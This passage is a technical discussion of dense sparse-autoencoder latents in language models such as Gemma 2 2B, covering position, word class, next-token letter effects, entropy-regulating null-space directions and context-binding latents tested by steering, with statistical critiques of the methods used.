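Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens each through Gemma 2 2B, about 5 million tokens in all. For each token, they measured the distance from the last full stop, from the last newline and from the start of the input. These distances stand in for position in the sentence, the paragraph and the whole context. They also computed the projection of the token's residual-stream vector on each dense latent's decoder vector, $p = d \cdot x$, and its Spearman correlation with each distance $t$:

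$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(R(p),\, R(t)\big)}{\sigma_{R(p)}\;\sigma_{R(t)}}$$

Here $R$ replaces each value with its rank in the sample. Because only ranks matter, ρ is 1 for any projection that always rises with distance, even if the rise slows. The two latents of an antipodal pair have correlations of opposite sign, so Sun and colleagues counted a latent as tracking position if |ρ| was above 0.4. There were clear groups of outliers for all three distances. Latents for sentence and paragraph position were prominent before layer 10, while latents for position in the context appeared throughout the model.

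It makes sense for a model to carry such a signal on every token, since knowing how long the sentence already is helps it predict a full stop, for example. But a correlation of 0.4 is modest. A straight-line fit would explain only 16% of the variance in the ranks (0.4² = 0.16), so a latent close to the cut-off varies mostly for other reasons.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports similar evidence from GPT-2 small, where the two densest latents at layer 8 were the same in every SAE examined. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the context. The other was active on about 35% and was stronger towards the beginning, except at the first token.

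The third densest latent in those SAEs marked the first token, where its activation was usually between 14.6 and 14.8. It was also active on about 30% of tokens, though a context has only one first token. The first-token label is therefore correct for the large activations but covers almost none of the tokens on which the latent is active. The paper conjectures that the smaller activations are interference from other directions that overlap with the first-token direction. If so, the model's first-token signal is sparse, and the latent is dense because the SAE also picks up this interference.

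### Using the projection instead of the activation

Sun and colleagues used the projection because they suspected that the direction carries information about position even on tokens where the latent is inactive.

There is also a statistical reason. A latent with a density of 0.1 has the same activation, zero, on 90% of tokens, so their ranks are tied. Suppose its projection rises perfectly with distance and it fires on the top tenth of tokens. The correlation between its *activation* and the distance is then only

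$$\sqrt{1 - 0.9^3} \approx 0.52$$

If the projection had a correlation of 0.7, equally strong across its range, the activation's correlation would be about 0.36, which is below the cut-off. At a density of 0.3, the factor is 0.81, so the correlation would fall much less. Using activations would therefore understate how sensitive sparser latents are to position.

However, the result describes a direction and may not apply to the latent. The encoder vector determines when the latent fires, and other features that overlap with the decoder vector add to the projection. Before labelling the latent itself, one should check that it fires at the positions where the projection is high.

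### Separating sentences from paragraphs

The distance from the last newline is only a proxy for position in the paragraph. Sun and colleagues tested whether latent 8680 in layer 5, which is strongest at the start of paragraphs, depends on that distance or on real paragraph breaks. When they added formatting newlines that did not start a new paragraph, the latent's pattern stayed the same, so they concluded that it tracks real paragraph breaks rather than the distance from a newline.

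This edit is better evidence than the correlation because it changes the newlines and leaves the words alone, although the result is shown for only one latent. Removing the newlines would be a useful test too. If the latent still became strong at the start of each former paragraph, it would be responding to the content. That is plausible, since a paragraph often opens with a sentence that states its topic. Latent 4341 in layer 5, which marks the beginnings of sentences, is also strongly active on topic sentences, and *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports dense latents that fire on them.

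The distances from the last full stop and the last newline are correlated because every new paragraph also starts a new sentence. The correlation is strongest when paragraphs are short. Suppose every sentence has 20 tokens:

| Sentences per paragraph | Correlation between the two distances |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 |

In two-sentence paragraphs, a latent that perfectly tracked position in the sentence and nothing else would have a correlation of 0.5 with position in the paragraph, so it would pass the 0.4 cut-off for both. Sun and colleagues counted latents that passed both tests as sentence latents in their overview, so it understates how many passed the paragraph test.

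An experimenter could separate the effects of the two distances by holding one constant at a time. They could look only at tokens that come fifth in their sentence and check whether the projection still changes with position in the paragraph, then do the reverse. If the projection changes with both distances, the latent may be a linear mix of the two signals, like the rotated axes in the previous section.

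### Position signals that rise and fall

A rank correlation can only detect a signal that mostly rises or mostly falls. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of position signal in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires it to track the number of characters since the last newline. A linear regression on the residual stream predicted this number with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest that the model stores it along a single direction.

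The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Ten learned features cover the curve, each active over a limited range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 characters. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the subspace containing the curve, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. This is evidence that the model uses the signal, which a correlation alone could not show.

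T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes similar latents in public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. One of the Gemma latents is most active about 69 characters into a line of 150. If its activity rose and fell symmetrically around the middle of the line, its rank correlation with position would be zero, even if position completely determined its activity. T-Tech found these latents by selecting those whose average activation varied most between positions. The automated descriptions of the latents often left out their connection to position.

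Neither study selected latents for density, and a latent that covers a short range of positions is less likely to be dense. But a dense latent with a low ρ may still be related to position. Plotting the average projection at each position would reveal a rise followed by a fall. The share of the projection's variance that these averages explain measures the relationship to position, whatever its shape.

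### Word class

Some dense latents in the early layers seem to respond to a token's part of speech. Sun and colleagues recorded dense latents' activations on 10,000 sentences (about 200,000 tokens) from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English in which every word has a part-of-speech tag. They merged similar tags, such as those for singular and plural nouns, and measured how well each category predicted whether a latent fired.

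Their measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a predictor that gives each token a score, the AUC is the probability that a random token on which the latent fires has a higher score than a random token on which it doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Here the score is only yes or no, so the AUC reduces to

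$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

where $a$ is the share of tokens in the category among those on which the latent fires, and $b$ is the same share among those on which it doesn't.

Nouns and proper nouns together predicted latent activity fairly well, while verbs, articles, prepositions and conjunctions did worse. Sun and colleagues then grouped nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as "meaningful words". This category predicted activity with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers, and they used 0.75 as the cut-off for classifying a latent as a meaningful-word latent.

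How much an AUC of 0.8 leaves unexplained depends on the latent's density. The table assumes that half of all tokens are meaningful words.

| Density of the latent | Share of its firings on meaningful words | Share of meaningful words on which it fires | Share of other tokens on which it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 39% | 1% |

In the first row, the latent follows the category with some false positives and false negatives. In the last row, it doesn't activate on most meaningful words, and the category doesn't explain which ones activate it.

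A mixture of several hundred rare features, each for particular words, could produce the last row. A latent that fired on an arbitrary 40% of meaningful words and on nothing else would have an AUC of 0.81. Even a latent that fired on a single rare noun would score slightly above 0.75, because all of its firings would be on meaningful words. A dense latent fires too often to represent only one rare noun, but it could still represent a long list of words.

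To tell whether a latent responds to a word class or to a list of particular words, one should also report how many meaningful words activate it and test it on words that weren't used to choose its label. If it responds to the class, it should fire about as often on new words from that class as on the original ones. If it responds to a list, its activity should depend heavily on the particular word.

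A category with different boundaries may also predict the latent's firing better. In layer 2, latent 15089 fires on meaningful words, and its antipodal partner, 13092, fires on function words such as "the" and "in". But the partner also fires on proper nouns, which Sun and colleagues count as meaningful. Latent 7507 in layer 3 fires selectively on proper nouns. Sun and colleagues settled on the broad category after narrower ones had predicted poorly, so any further change would need a test on new sentences.

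Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) controlled for memorised words in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. They trained a classifier to predict parts of speech from the latents of an SAE at layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, with an accuracy of 0.88. When they gave each word form a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred, and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to 0.54. The latents therefore carry enough information about particular words for a classifier to predict even meaningless categories fairly well, but it predicted the real ones much better. The same control would be useful for dense latents.

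The results of Bondielli and colleagues also suggest that a word class need not have a latent of its own. For each class, they added latents in descending order of weight until at least one was active on 95% of the words in that class. These groups contained 498 latents in total, 12% of which belonged to more than one class. A classifier that used only these latents was almost as accurate (0.87) as one that used all of the about 130,000 latents active in the corpus. They didn't select latents for density, and they studied a late layer of a different model, so their results don't contradict the findings in Gemma's early layers.

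The experimenters also found that a latent that responds to a word's position can appear to respond to its class. Some latents in these groups responded to the first token of a sentence, whatever its class. When the experimenters put a word of another class in front, the activations moved to the new first word. This edit is therefore worth making before accepting a label based on word class. A few of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues classified passed two of their tests, often including the meaningful-word test.

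### Dense features in a cross-layer transcoder

Broad properties of the text also seem to explain dense features in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of April 2025, Chen and Batson examined ten of the model's dense transcoder features and could interpret six. Many of the six concern syntax, grammar or the way text divides into tokens. The densest feature responds to content words, much like the meaningful-word latents in Gemma. Others respond to newlines, commas, places where a sentence is unlikely to end, and possible ends of sentences or clauses.

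They called these their best attempts at interpretation. Commas and newlines are easy to detect automatically, so someone with access to the features could calculate an AUC for those two labels. The test data should be broad, as another note in the same collection shows. One feature seemed, in a public dataset, to be specifically about making bombs, but a username containing "bomb" activated it more strongly than any example in that dataset.

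Unlike dense SAE latents, the ten features do not form antipodal pairs. The features for content words, newlines and commas have cosine similarities of about 0.5 with one another. The two features with the most nearly opposite meanings are for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and places where it might, and their cosine similarity is only −0.14.

The difference arises because a transcoder doesn't rebuild the vector that it reads. It reads the residual stream and predicts the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers. In the notation of *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, the features at layer $\ell$ and the predicted output at layer $\ell'$ are

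$$f^{\ell} = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} f^{\ell} + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

Each feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for each layer from its own onward. Chen and Batson concatenated each feature's decoder vectors and computed cosines between the results. These cosines therefore measure whether two features have similar effects on the feed-forward outputs, not whether they respond to opposite sides of one signal.

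Suppose the residual stream contains a signed quantity $c$ along a direction $d$. An SAE needs latents along both $d$ and $-d$ to reconstruct it. Now suppose the feed-forward layer writes a vector $u$ when $c$ is positive and a vector $v$ when it is negative. A transcoder can represent this with two features whose encoder vectors are opposite and whose decoder vectors are $u$ and $v$. Because the feed-forward layer is nonlinear, $u$ and $v$ can be at any angle to each other. If the layer writes nothing when $c$ is negative, the transcoder needs only the feature for positive $c$.

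The lack of pairs in the transcoder therefore doesn't contradict the pairs in SAEs. Comparing the encoder vectors would be fairer because they read from the residual stream, but Chen and Batson reported cosines only for the decoders.

### Checking that the property holds in every text

A strong correlation across many kinds of text is good evidence for one broad meaning, because a latent that marked a different topic in each text would be unlikely to follow position or word class so closely. A moderate correlation is more ambiguous. A pooled correlation with position of about 0.4 could come from a latent with a correlation of 0.4 in every text, or from one with a correlation of 0.8 in half the texts and none in the rest.

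Calculating ρ separately for each text would distinguish these cases, but the result for a single text can be misleading. A latent that marks a topic often stays active for a long stretch. Its activity will correlate negatively with position if the stretch comes early in the text and positively if it comes late. These chance correlations can be large, but their signs should vary between texts, so the correlations should mostly cancel when pooled. A position latent's correlation should have the same sign in nearly every text. For word class, one can compare the AUC between genres in the same way.

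If the relation is weak but consistent, the direction may carry a broad property together with something else. One can look for the something else by subtracting the average projection for each position or word class and studying the remainder. If the remainder varies with the topic of each text, "position" describes only part of what the direction carries. Readers can miss such cases in Sun and colleagues' overview, because it assigned each latent that passed several tests to a single category.

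## Testing for a fixed effect on the output

Some dense latents don't correspond to any property of the text that activates them, but have the same recognisable effect on the model's next prediction wherever they fire. Reading the passages where they fire won't reveal this, because the effect is on which token the model predicts next, or its confidence in that prediction. The effect is easiest to find after the last layer, where only a normalisation step and one matrix lie between the residual stream and the output.

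That matrix is the unembedding matrix, $W_U$. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, which in Gemma 2 2B means about 256,000 rows of 2,304 numbers. The model multiplies it by the normalised residual-stream vector to get a number called a logit for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a latent has decoder vector $d$, the entries of $W_U d$ give its direct effect on every logit, apart from the scale that the normalisation applies. Sorting the vocabulary by these entries shows which tokens the latent promotes and which it suppresses.

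### Alphabet latents

For each latent in the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 25, Sun and colleagues took the 100 tokens that the latent promotes most and the 100 that it suppresses most. They then checked whether at least 90% of either list began with the same character, ignoring spaces. They found 114 such latents, including the 21 dense ones mentioned earlier. The table gives some examples.

| Latent | Letters | Density | Share of the 100 tokens | Some of the tokens |
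|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15287 | R | 0.16 | 98% | RI, rb, getR, RS |
| 30 | T | 0.16 | 99% | TT, TC, tc, TG |
| 4664 | C | 0.14 | 93% | getC, CC, setC, Cs |
| 2651 | U | 0.11 | 93% | UA, UT, UU, UD |
| 14857 | Cu | 0.006 | 91% | Cur, cur, CUR, Kur |
| 357 | Br | 0.006 | 91% | BR, Br, Bra |

About 20% of the dense latents pass this test, compared with 0.6% of the other latents (93 of roughly 16,280), so dense latents are about 35 times as likely to pass. Counting how many random directions pass would be another useful baseline, because tokens that share a first letter may have similar rows in $W_U$.

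Many letters have several latents. Some cover a broad set of short tokens that share only the first letter, while others cover longer tokens that share two or more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE represents one broad feature with several narrower latents. The C and Cu latents seem to have the same kind of function, but the C latent fires over 20 times as often, so density here seems to reflect the breadth of a latent's category.

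These latents relate to the first letter of the *next* token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that respond to the first letter of the *current* token, so a label such as "the letter R" would be ambiguous.

Labeling latent 2651 "the next word starts with U" would also be wrong. The latent fires on 11% of tokens, and far fewer than 11% of English words begin with U, so it must often fire when the next token begins with something else. It may slightly adjust the next-token probabilities. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports a similar pattern for neurons that suppress a set of tokens. They fire far more often when the next token does belong to that set, perhaps because the model uses them when such a token is plausible but not certain.

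The projection shows which logits a latent raises or lowers, but not how much this changes the model's predictions on real text. To measure that, an experimenter could ablate latent 2651 and record the change in the total probability of tokens beginning with U. The projection is also less reliable in earlier layers, since later layers can amplify, cancel or transform what a latent adds.

### Effects on other sets of tokens

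The 90% rule can only find groups of tokens that share a letter. The distribution of a component's effects over the whole vocabulary can reveal other groups. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* uses this approach to distinguish three kinds of neuron:

- Prediction neurons strongly promote a small set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leave most others alone.
- Suppression neurons do the reverse, for example to tokens that contain an open parenthesis.
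- Partition neurons shift most of the vocabulary, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing the rest.

The effect on a token's logit can also depend on how common the token is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons that raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. The top 100 tokens for such a neuron might look like an arbitrary list of rare words, so the test should correlate the effects with log frequency across the whole vocabulary.

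One of these neurons, in Pythia 410M, promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur. So the signs of a latent's logit effects alone don't show how it changes the final distribution.

### Directions that hardly affect the logits

For another group of dense latents, the vocabulary projection finds almost nothing. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix explains why:

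$$W_U = U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}$$

The columns $v_1, \dots, v_{2304}$ of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream. Moving the normalised vector by one unit along $v_i$ changes the logits by a vector of length $\sigma_i$, the corresponding singular value in $\Sigma$. The last columns have the smallest singular values, so moving along them has very little direct effect on any logit. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. They call the directions after this drop an effective null space.

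Sun and colleagues measured how much of each latent's encoder vector $w$ lies along the last ten of these directions in Gemma 2 2B. They describe the measure as a fraction of the vector's norm (its length), but the formula in the paper is

$$\alpha_{10} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{10} v_{-j}^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where $v_{-j}$ is the *j*th vector from the end. This adds up signed projections, so they can cancel. If a unit vector has projections of 0.3 and −0.3 on two of the directions and none on the others, the formula gives 0, although the part of the vector in the subspace has a length of 0.42. The result also depends on the signs of the singular vectors, which are arbitrary. Stolfo and colleagues used a measure without these problems for the output weights of neurons. Applied to $w$, it is

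$$\rho = \frac{\lVert V_0^{\top} w \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the chosen singular vectors.

The printed formula is probably a mistake. It would give opposite values to the two latents of an antipodal pair, so at most one of them could exceed a positive threshold. Yet Sun and colleagues kept only one latent from each pair "to avoid redundancy", which suggests that both had exceeded the threshold.

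On average, a random direction in 2,304 dimensions has 10/2,304, or 0.43%, of its squared length in a given ten-dimensional subspace. The typical value of $\rho$ is the square root of that, about 0.066. Sun and colleagues call a latent nullspace-aligned if its value is above 0.2, about three times as high. Out of 16,384 random vectors, about 20 would pass this threshold by chance under the printed formula, but almost certainly none would under the unsigned measure, so the unsigned measure is the better choice for repeating the analysis.

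But 0.2 is a low threshold for "aligned". A latent at that threshold has only 4% of its squared length in the subspace. The measure also uses the encoder vector, while a latent's effect on the output depends on its decoder vector, so $\rho$ is worth computing for both.

In the SAE for layer 25, 0.4% of latents reach the threshold. Of these, 75% are dense, and these dense latents make up 40% of all the dense latents in that SAE. The SAE has about 105 dense latents in total, so a little over 40 of them are nullspace-aligned. They are hard to interpret from the tokens on which they fire. The tokens they promote are mostly uninterpretable "under-trained" ones that were rare in the model's training data. Sorting the vocabulary by effect always produces a top 100, even when every effect is tiny, so one should check the size of the effects before interpreting the list.

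### How such a direction can change the model's certainty

A direction that barely affects the logits directly can still change them through normalisation. Before the unembedding, Gemma 2 applies RMSNorm, which rescales the residual-stream vector $x$ to a fixed length:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\lVert x \rVert}\,x$$

Here $n$ is the number of dimensions. The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and a set of learned weights, which researchers usually fold into $W_U$. Suppose $x = y + z_0$, where $z_0$ lies in the effective null space and $y$ is perpendicular to it. The logits are then approximately

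$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{\lVert y \rVert^2 + \lVert z_0 \rVert^2}}\;W_U\,y$$

A longer $z_0$ makes the denominator larger and shrinks all the logits by the same factor. This has the same effect as raising the sampling temperature, which makes the probabilities more even but keeps the tokens in the same ranking. The usual measure of evenness is the entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is zero when one token has probability 1.

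In this example, there are three possible tokens and $y$ has a length of 12.

| Length of $z_0$ | Length of $x$ | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 15 | 3.2, 1.6, 0 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 20 | 2.4, 1.2, 0 | 0.72, 0.22, 0.07 | 0.75 |

An experimenter can test this mechanism by removing the null-space part but still dividing by the original length. If the part affects the output only through normalisation, the logits should not change.

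This idea came from research on neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a neuron in the last layer of a GPT-2 Medium model that has unusually large weights but less effect on the relative sizes of the logits than any other neuron. Since training penalises large weights, the neuron was probably useful in some other way. When the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, the normalisation scale and the entropy rose, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Another neuron, which writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.89), lowered the entropy. The two neurons can have opposite effects if the residual stream usually has a nonzero component along the direction, because increasing the size of that component lengthens the vector and moderately reducing it shortens the vector.

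Stolfo and colleagues then applied the frozen-scale test to six of these "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small and to 100 randomly chosen neurons. They fixed each neuron at its mean activation and measured how much the loss changed, both with the normalisation scale free to vary and with it held constant. For the random neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, holding the scale constant removed much of the change in loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

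In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the same mechanism by replacing the normalisation layers of GPT-2 models with linear ones and fine-tuning the models to compensate. Fixing any of the top three entropy neurons at its mean increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the model without normalisation. Fine-tuning with the normalisation in place also weakened the neurons but did not disable them.

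### Ablating nullspace latents

Sun and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in dense latents. They removed the information along a latent's decoder direction by setting the residual stream's component in that direction to match that of the SAE's decoder bias. They then measured how this changed the entropy of the model's predictions on 10,000 tokens of web text. The test covered the latents with an alignment above 0.3, one from each antipodal pair, and 50 random latents.

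Some nullspace latents changed the entropy much more than the random ones did, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Ablating the direction it shares with its partner, latent 13748, lowered the entropy. Freezing the RMSNorm scale made this drop substantially smaller. The combined activation of the two latents also correlated strongly with the model's output entropy.

The comparison with random latents is the weakest part of this evidence. Most latents are sparse, so removing a random one's direction probably changes the activations less than removing a dense one's. Dense latents that lie outside the null space and have similar variance would make a better control. The frozen-scale comparison avoids this problem because it uses the same ablation in both conditions.

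Freezing the scale did not remove the entire effect. No layers after layer 25 could respond to the ablation, so the remaining effect must be a direct one on the logits. This is plausible for latents that lie only partly in the null space. Stolfo and colleagues found that normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and the first-generation Gemma 2B. These results give reason to doubt that Gemma 2's entropy latents work only through normalisation.

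Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, so alignment with the null space doesn't establish a latent's function. Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents may carry the signal for an attention sink. Attention heads copy information between tokens and must distribute a fixed total amount of attention. When a head has nothing useful to copy, it directs most of this attention to the first token, where the attention has little effect.

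In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) linked this behaviour to the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in Llama 2 models. Removing the signals in these directions from the first token alone made Llama 2 13B's predictions much worse. Swapping these signals between texts, which changes every token except the first, did not cause the same damage.

This suggestion has two problems for a dense latent in layer 25. First, the sink signal is strongest on the first token, and Cancedda found that only about 3% of the other token-and-layer combinations attracted attention in a comparable way, which is well below a density of 0.1. Second, the last few layers of Llama 2 13B erase the signal, as one might expect when hardly any attention heads remain to use it.

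A signal that makes attention heads attend to the first token could be dense, because a head may need to switch off at any point in the text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports neurons with this effect in GPT-2 Medium. To test for it in Gemma, one could ablate nullspace latents in the earlier layers and measure how much later heads attend to the first token.

### Latents along the first principal component

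Principal-component latents remain unexplained. One antipodal pair at each layer of Gemma 2 2B reconstructs most of the first principal component. Sun and colleagues found that the latents closest to this component generally have no obvious interpretation and don't belong to any of their other classes. At layer 12, using SAEs with a different L0 or dictionary size neither removed these latents nor significantly increased their number. Their presence therefore doesn't seem to depend on one particular setting, but this result doesn't show what the model uses the direction for, if anything.

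Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, hypothesise that activations contain a dense part that occupies only a few dimensions, matters to the model's computation and is unsuited to a sparse description. They propose that this part is a major source of dense latents, and they add a small linear component alongside the SAE to absorb it. If they are right, a principal-component latent may be one axis of this dense part rather than a single feature with its own function.

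Some tests of these latents' effects on the output would take little compute. In the final layer, one could check whether their effects on the logits follow token frequency. Cancedda reports that the direction with the largest singular value in Llama 2's unembedding matrix closely reflects token frequency, though the direction with the most effect on the logits need not be the one with the most variance. One could also ablate the pair with and without a frozen normalisation scale, since a direction with so much variance may contribute a lot to the vector's length. At layer 12, one would have to run the later layers and measure the effect on the final output.

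### Does a fixed function count as a meaning?

Under the assumption of fixed meaning, a direction represents a particular property and has a particular effect on the output. The description "regulates entropy" covers only the effect. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares components that regulate entropy to motor neurons, because they seem to carry out an action more than they represent a feature.

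The correlation between latents 13748 and 14325 and the output entropy does not by itself show that these latents represent the model's uncertainty, because some correlation is inevitable if they help to cause the entropy. A fairer test would be to ablate the pair, measure the entropy of the resulting predictions, and check whether the latents' original activations still predict it.

A component that raises entropy is not necessarily active when entropy is high. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues repeated a passage of 100 tokens, which made the model much more confident the second time. One entropy neuron became more active during the repetition. When they capped its activation at its average from the first reading, entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron was reducing the model's confidence when entropy was already low, so "active when the model is uncertain" would have been the wrong label.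 They describe its role as hedging because it makes correct predictions slightly worse but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

This test can also produce false positives. A latent's decoder vector is fixed, so after the last layer its direct effect on the logits has the same proportions in every text, even if the latent mixes unrelated concepts such as bridges, sauces and plaintiffs. A constant effect there is therefore no evidence of a single meaning. The test should instead be whether a short description, such as "tokens beginning with R", covers the effect. In the middle layers, a constant effect is more informative, because later layers may respond to the same vector differently in different texts.

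By this standard, an alphabet latent has a simple function, and probably a meaning too if it fires where its letter is a plausible continuation. An entropy latent fits the definition of a generic direction if its effect is the same in new texts. Both are consistent with the assumption that a direction has one fixed meaning, provided that "meaning" includes a function, but they are a reason not to look for that meaning only in the passages that activate a latent.

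The description of the function may still be incomplete. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons changes whether a model answers from the prompt or from its stored knowledge, and does so more than ablating random sets of neurons. Rescaling all the logits equally cannot change which token is most probable, so if the model always outputs that token, the neurons must have some effect beyond rescaling. Anyone who labels a dense latent "regulates entropy" should therefore check how often ablating it changes the top prediction, as well as how much it changes the entropy.

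## Testing for a meaning that changes with context

Some dense latents track no obvious property of the text and have no recognisable effect of their own on the output, yet within any one document they seem to mark something specific. Sun and colleagues found several in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and called them context-binding latents, because each seemed to become tied to a main idea of whatever text the model was processing. These latents most directly challenge the assumption that a direction has one fixed meaning. The evidence comes from where they fire, explanations that a language model wrote for one of them, and a steering experiment.

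### Long runs and changes of topic

Sun and colleagues first noticed that these latents stay active over long stretches of consecutive tokens, and that position doesn't explain this. To measure it, they divided a latent's average run length by the length expected if it fired on each token independently. For a latent with density $f$, the expected length is $1/(1-f)$ tokens, or 1.33 at a density of 0.25. An average run of eight tokens would then give a normalised run length of 6.

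That baseline is easy to beat because almost any direction will produce long runs. Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding text accounts for much of a token's activation, so the projection onto almost any direction will change slowly. A fairer comparison would be a random direction with a threshold that gives it the same density as the latent.

Lubana and colleagues' method, Temporal Feature Analysis, also offers a way to check whether a latent carries slow-moving information. It splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a remainder orthogonal to that part. The predictable part tracks things like the events of a story or the turns of a dialogue. A latent that marks the current topic should depend mainly on the predictable part, while a latent for word class should depend more on the remainder.

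The content of the runs is better evidence than their length. As mentioned earlier, the two latents of a pair often take turns as the text moves from one subject to another. Sun and colleagues describe three pairs, with two texts for each:

| Pair | Layer | First latent active on | Second latent active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7541 / 2009 | 12 | Facts about a casino | Looking for a buyer |
| 7541 / 2009 | 12 | Healthcare | A press conference |
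| 14906 / 14599 | 12 | Descriptions of a game | The teams, and winning or losing |
| 14906 / 14599 | 12 | Text or numbers about sunrise | Years or locations |
| 15275 / 11449 | 13 | Children's mental health | Mentions of a podcast |
| 15275 / 11449 | 13 | Promotions at a restaurant chain | Financial measures |

They suggest that such a direction works as a register, a storage slot that tracks whichever concept is active. Some of these examples could also fit a fixed meaning. A search for a buyer and a press conference are both events, while facts about a casino and healthcare could both be background. The pair 7541/2009 might always separate background from events, which would be a broad but constant meaning, and two texts are too few to rule this out.

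### Explanations from one text and from many

Sun and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to explain latent 7541 from sets of five passages in which the latent was active. When all five passages came from the same text, the explanations were specific, such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music". When the passages came from different texts, the explanations were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

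A direction whose meaning changes with context would produce this contrast, but Sun and colleagues point out that an explanation of any latent may overfit a single context. The baseline is again a random direction, explained using the same texts.

The vague explanations may also be useful evidence. At least four of the ten that Sun and colleagues list describe references to specific or named concepts or entities. This description could fit almost any text, since most prose refers to specific things, or it could roughly describe a broad property that the latent marks everywhere. Scoring this description on new texts, against random directions with the same density, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

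### The steering experiment

To find out what these directions do, Sun and colleagues steered the model along them. They followed the same steps for each antipodal pair:

1. They took passages of at least 400 tokens from RedPajama, a public collection of training text. Each passage ended at a natural point, after a newline.
2. In each passage, they collected the phrases of at least five consecutive tokens on which one of the two latents was active.
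3. They let Gemma 2 2B continue the passage without steering. Gemini then judged whether the continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
4. They generated two more continuations, one with steering toward each latent, and had Gemini judge them in the same way.

The steering acted on the last token during generation. If $Q$ holds perpendicular unit vectors spanning the pair's subspace, $d_i$ is the chosen latent's direction and $a_i$ is its earlier activation in that passage, the new activation is

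$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x + 2a_i d_i$$

The two latents point in nearly opposite directions, so without the subtraction, the model's existing activation along that line would add to the intervention in one condition and partly cancel it in the other.

An unsteered continuation may already resemble one latent's phrases, so Sun and colleagues counted only flips, the cases where steering changed the judgement. A flip is correct if the new judgement matches the latent they steered toward. Suppose the unsteered continuation gives more facts about the casino, and the steered one is about finding a buyer. This flip is correct if they steered toward latent 2009 and wrong if they steered toward latent 7541.

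The experimenters steered each text both ways and removed the subspace in both steered conditions. Random variation between continuations and the removal itself should therefore each cause as many wrong flips as correct ones, so a pair whose steering direction made no difference would score about 50%.

The layer 13 pair 15275/11449 scored 81.5% and the layer 12 pair 14906/14599 scored 76.5%, both above the 75% threshold Sun and colleagues used to classify a pair as context-binding. These scores exclude texts on which steering changed nothing, so they don't measure how strong the effect is. Forty flips would be a large effect in 100 steered continuations but a small one in 1,000.

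### Allowing for luck and selection

Sun and colleagues compared pairs that had at least 40 flips and at least one latent with a density above 0.2. If each flip were a coin toss, the probability of 30 or more correct flips in 40 would be

$$\sum_{k=30}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\, 2^{-40} \approx 0.0011$$

or about 1 in 900. But the reported pairs are the best of many, and the best of many useless pairs will also look good. Among 100 pairs with 40 coin tosses each, the top score would typically be around 70%, and there would be about a 10% chance that at least one reached 75%.

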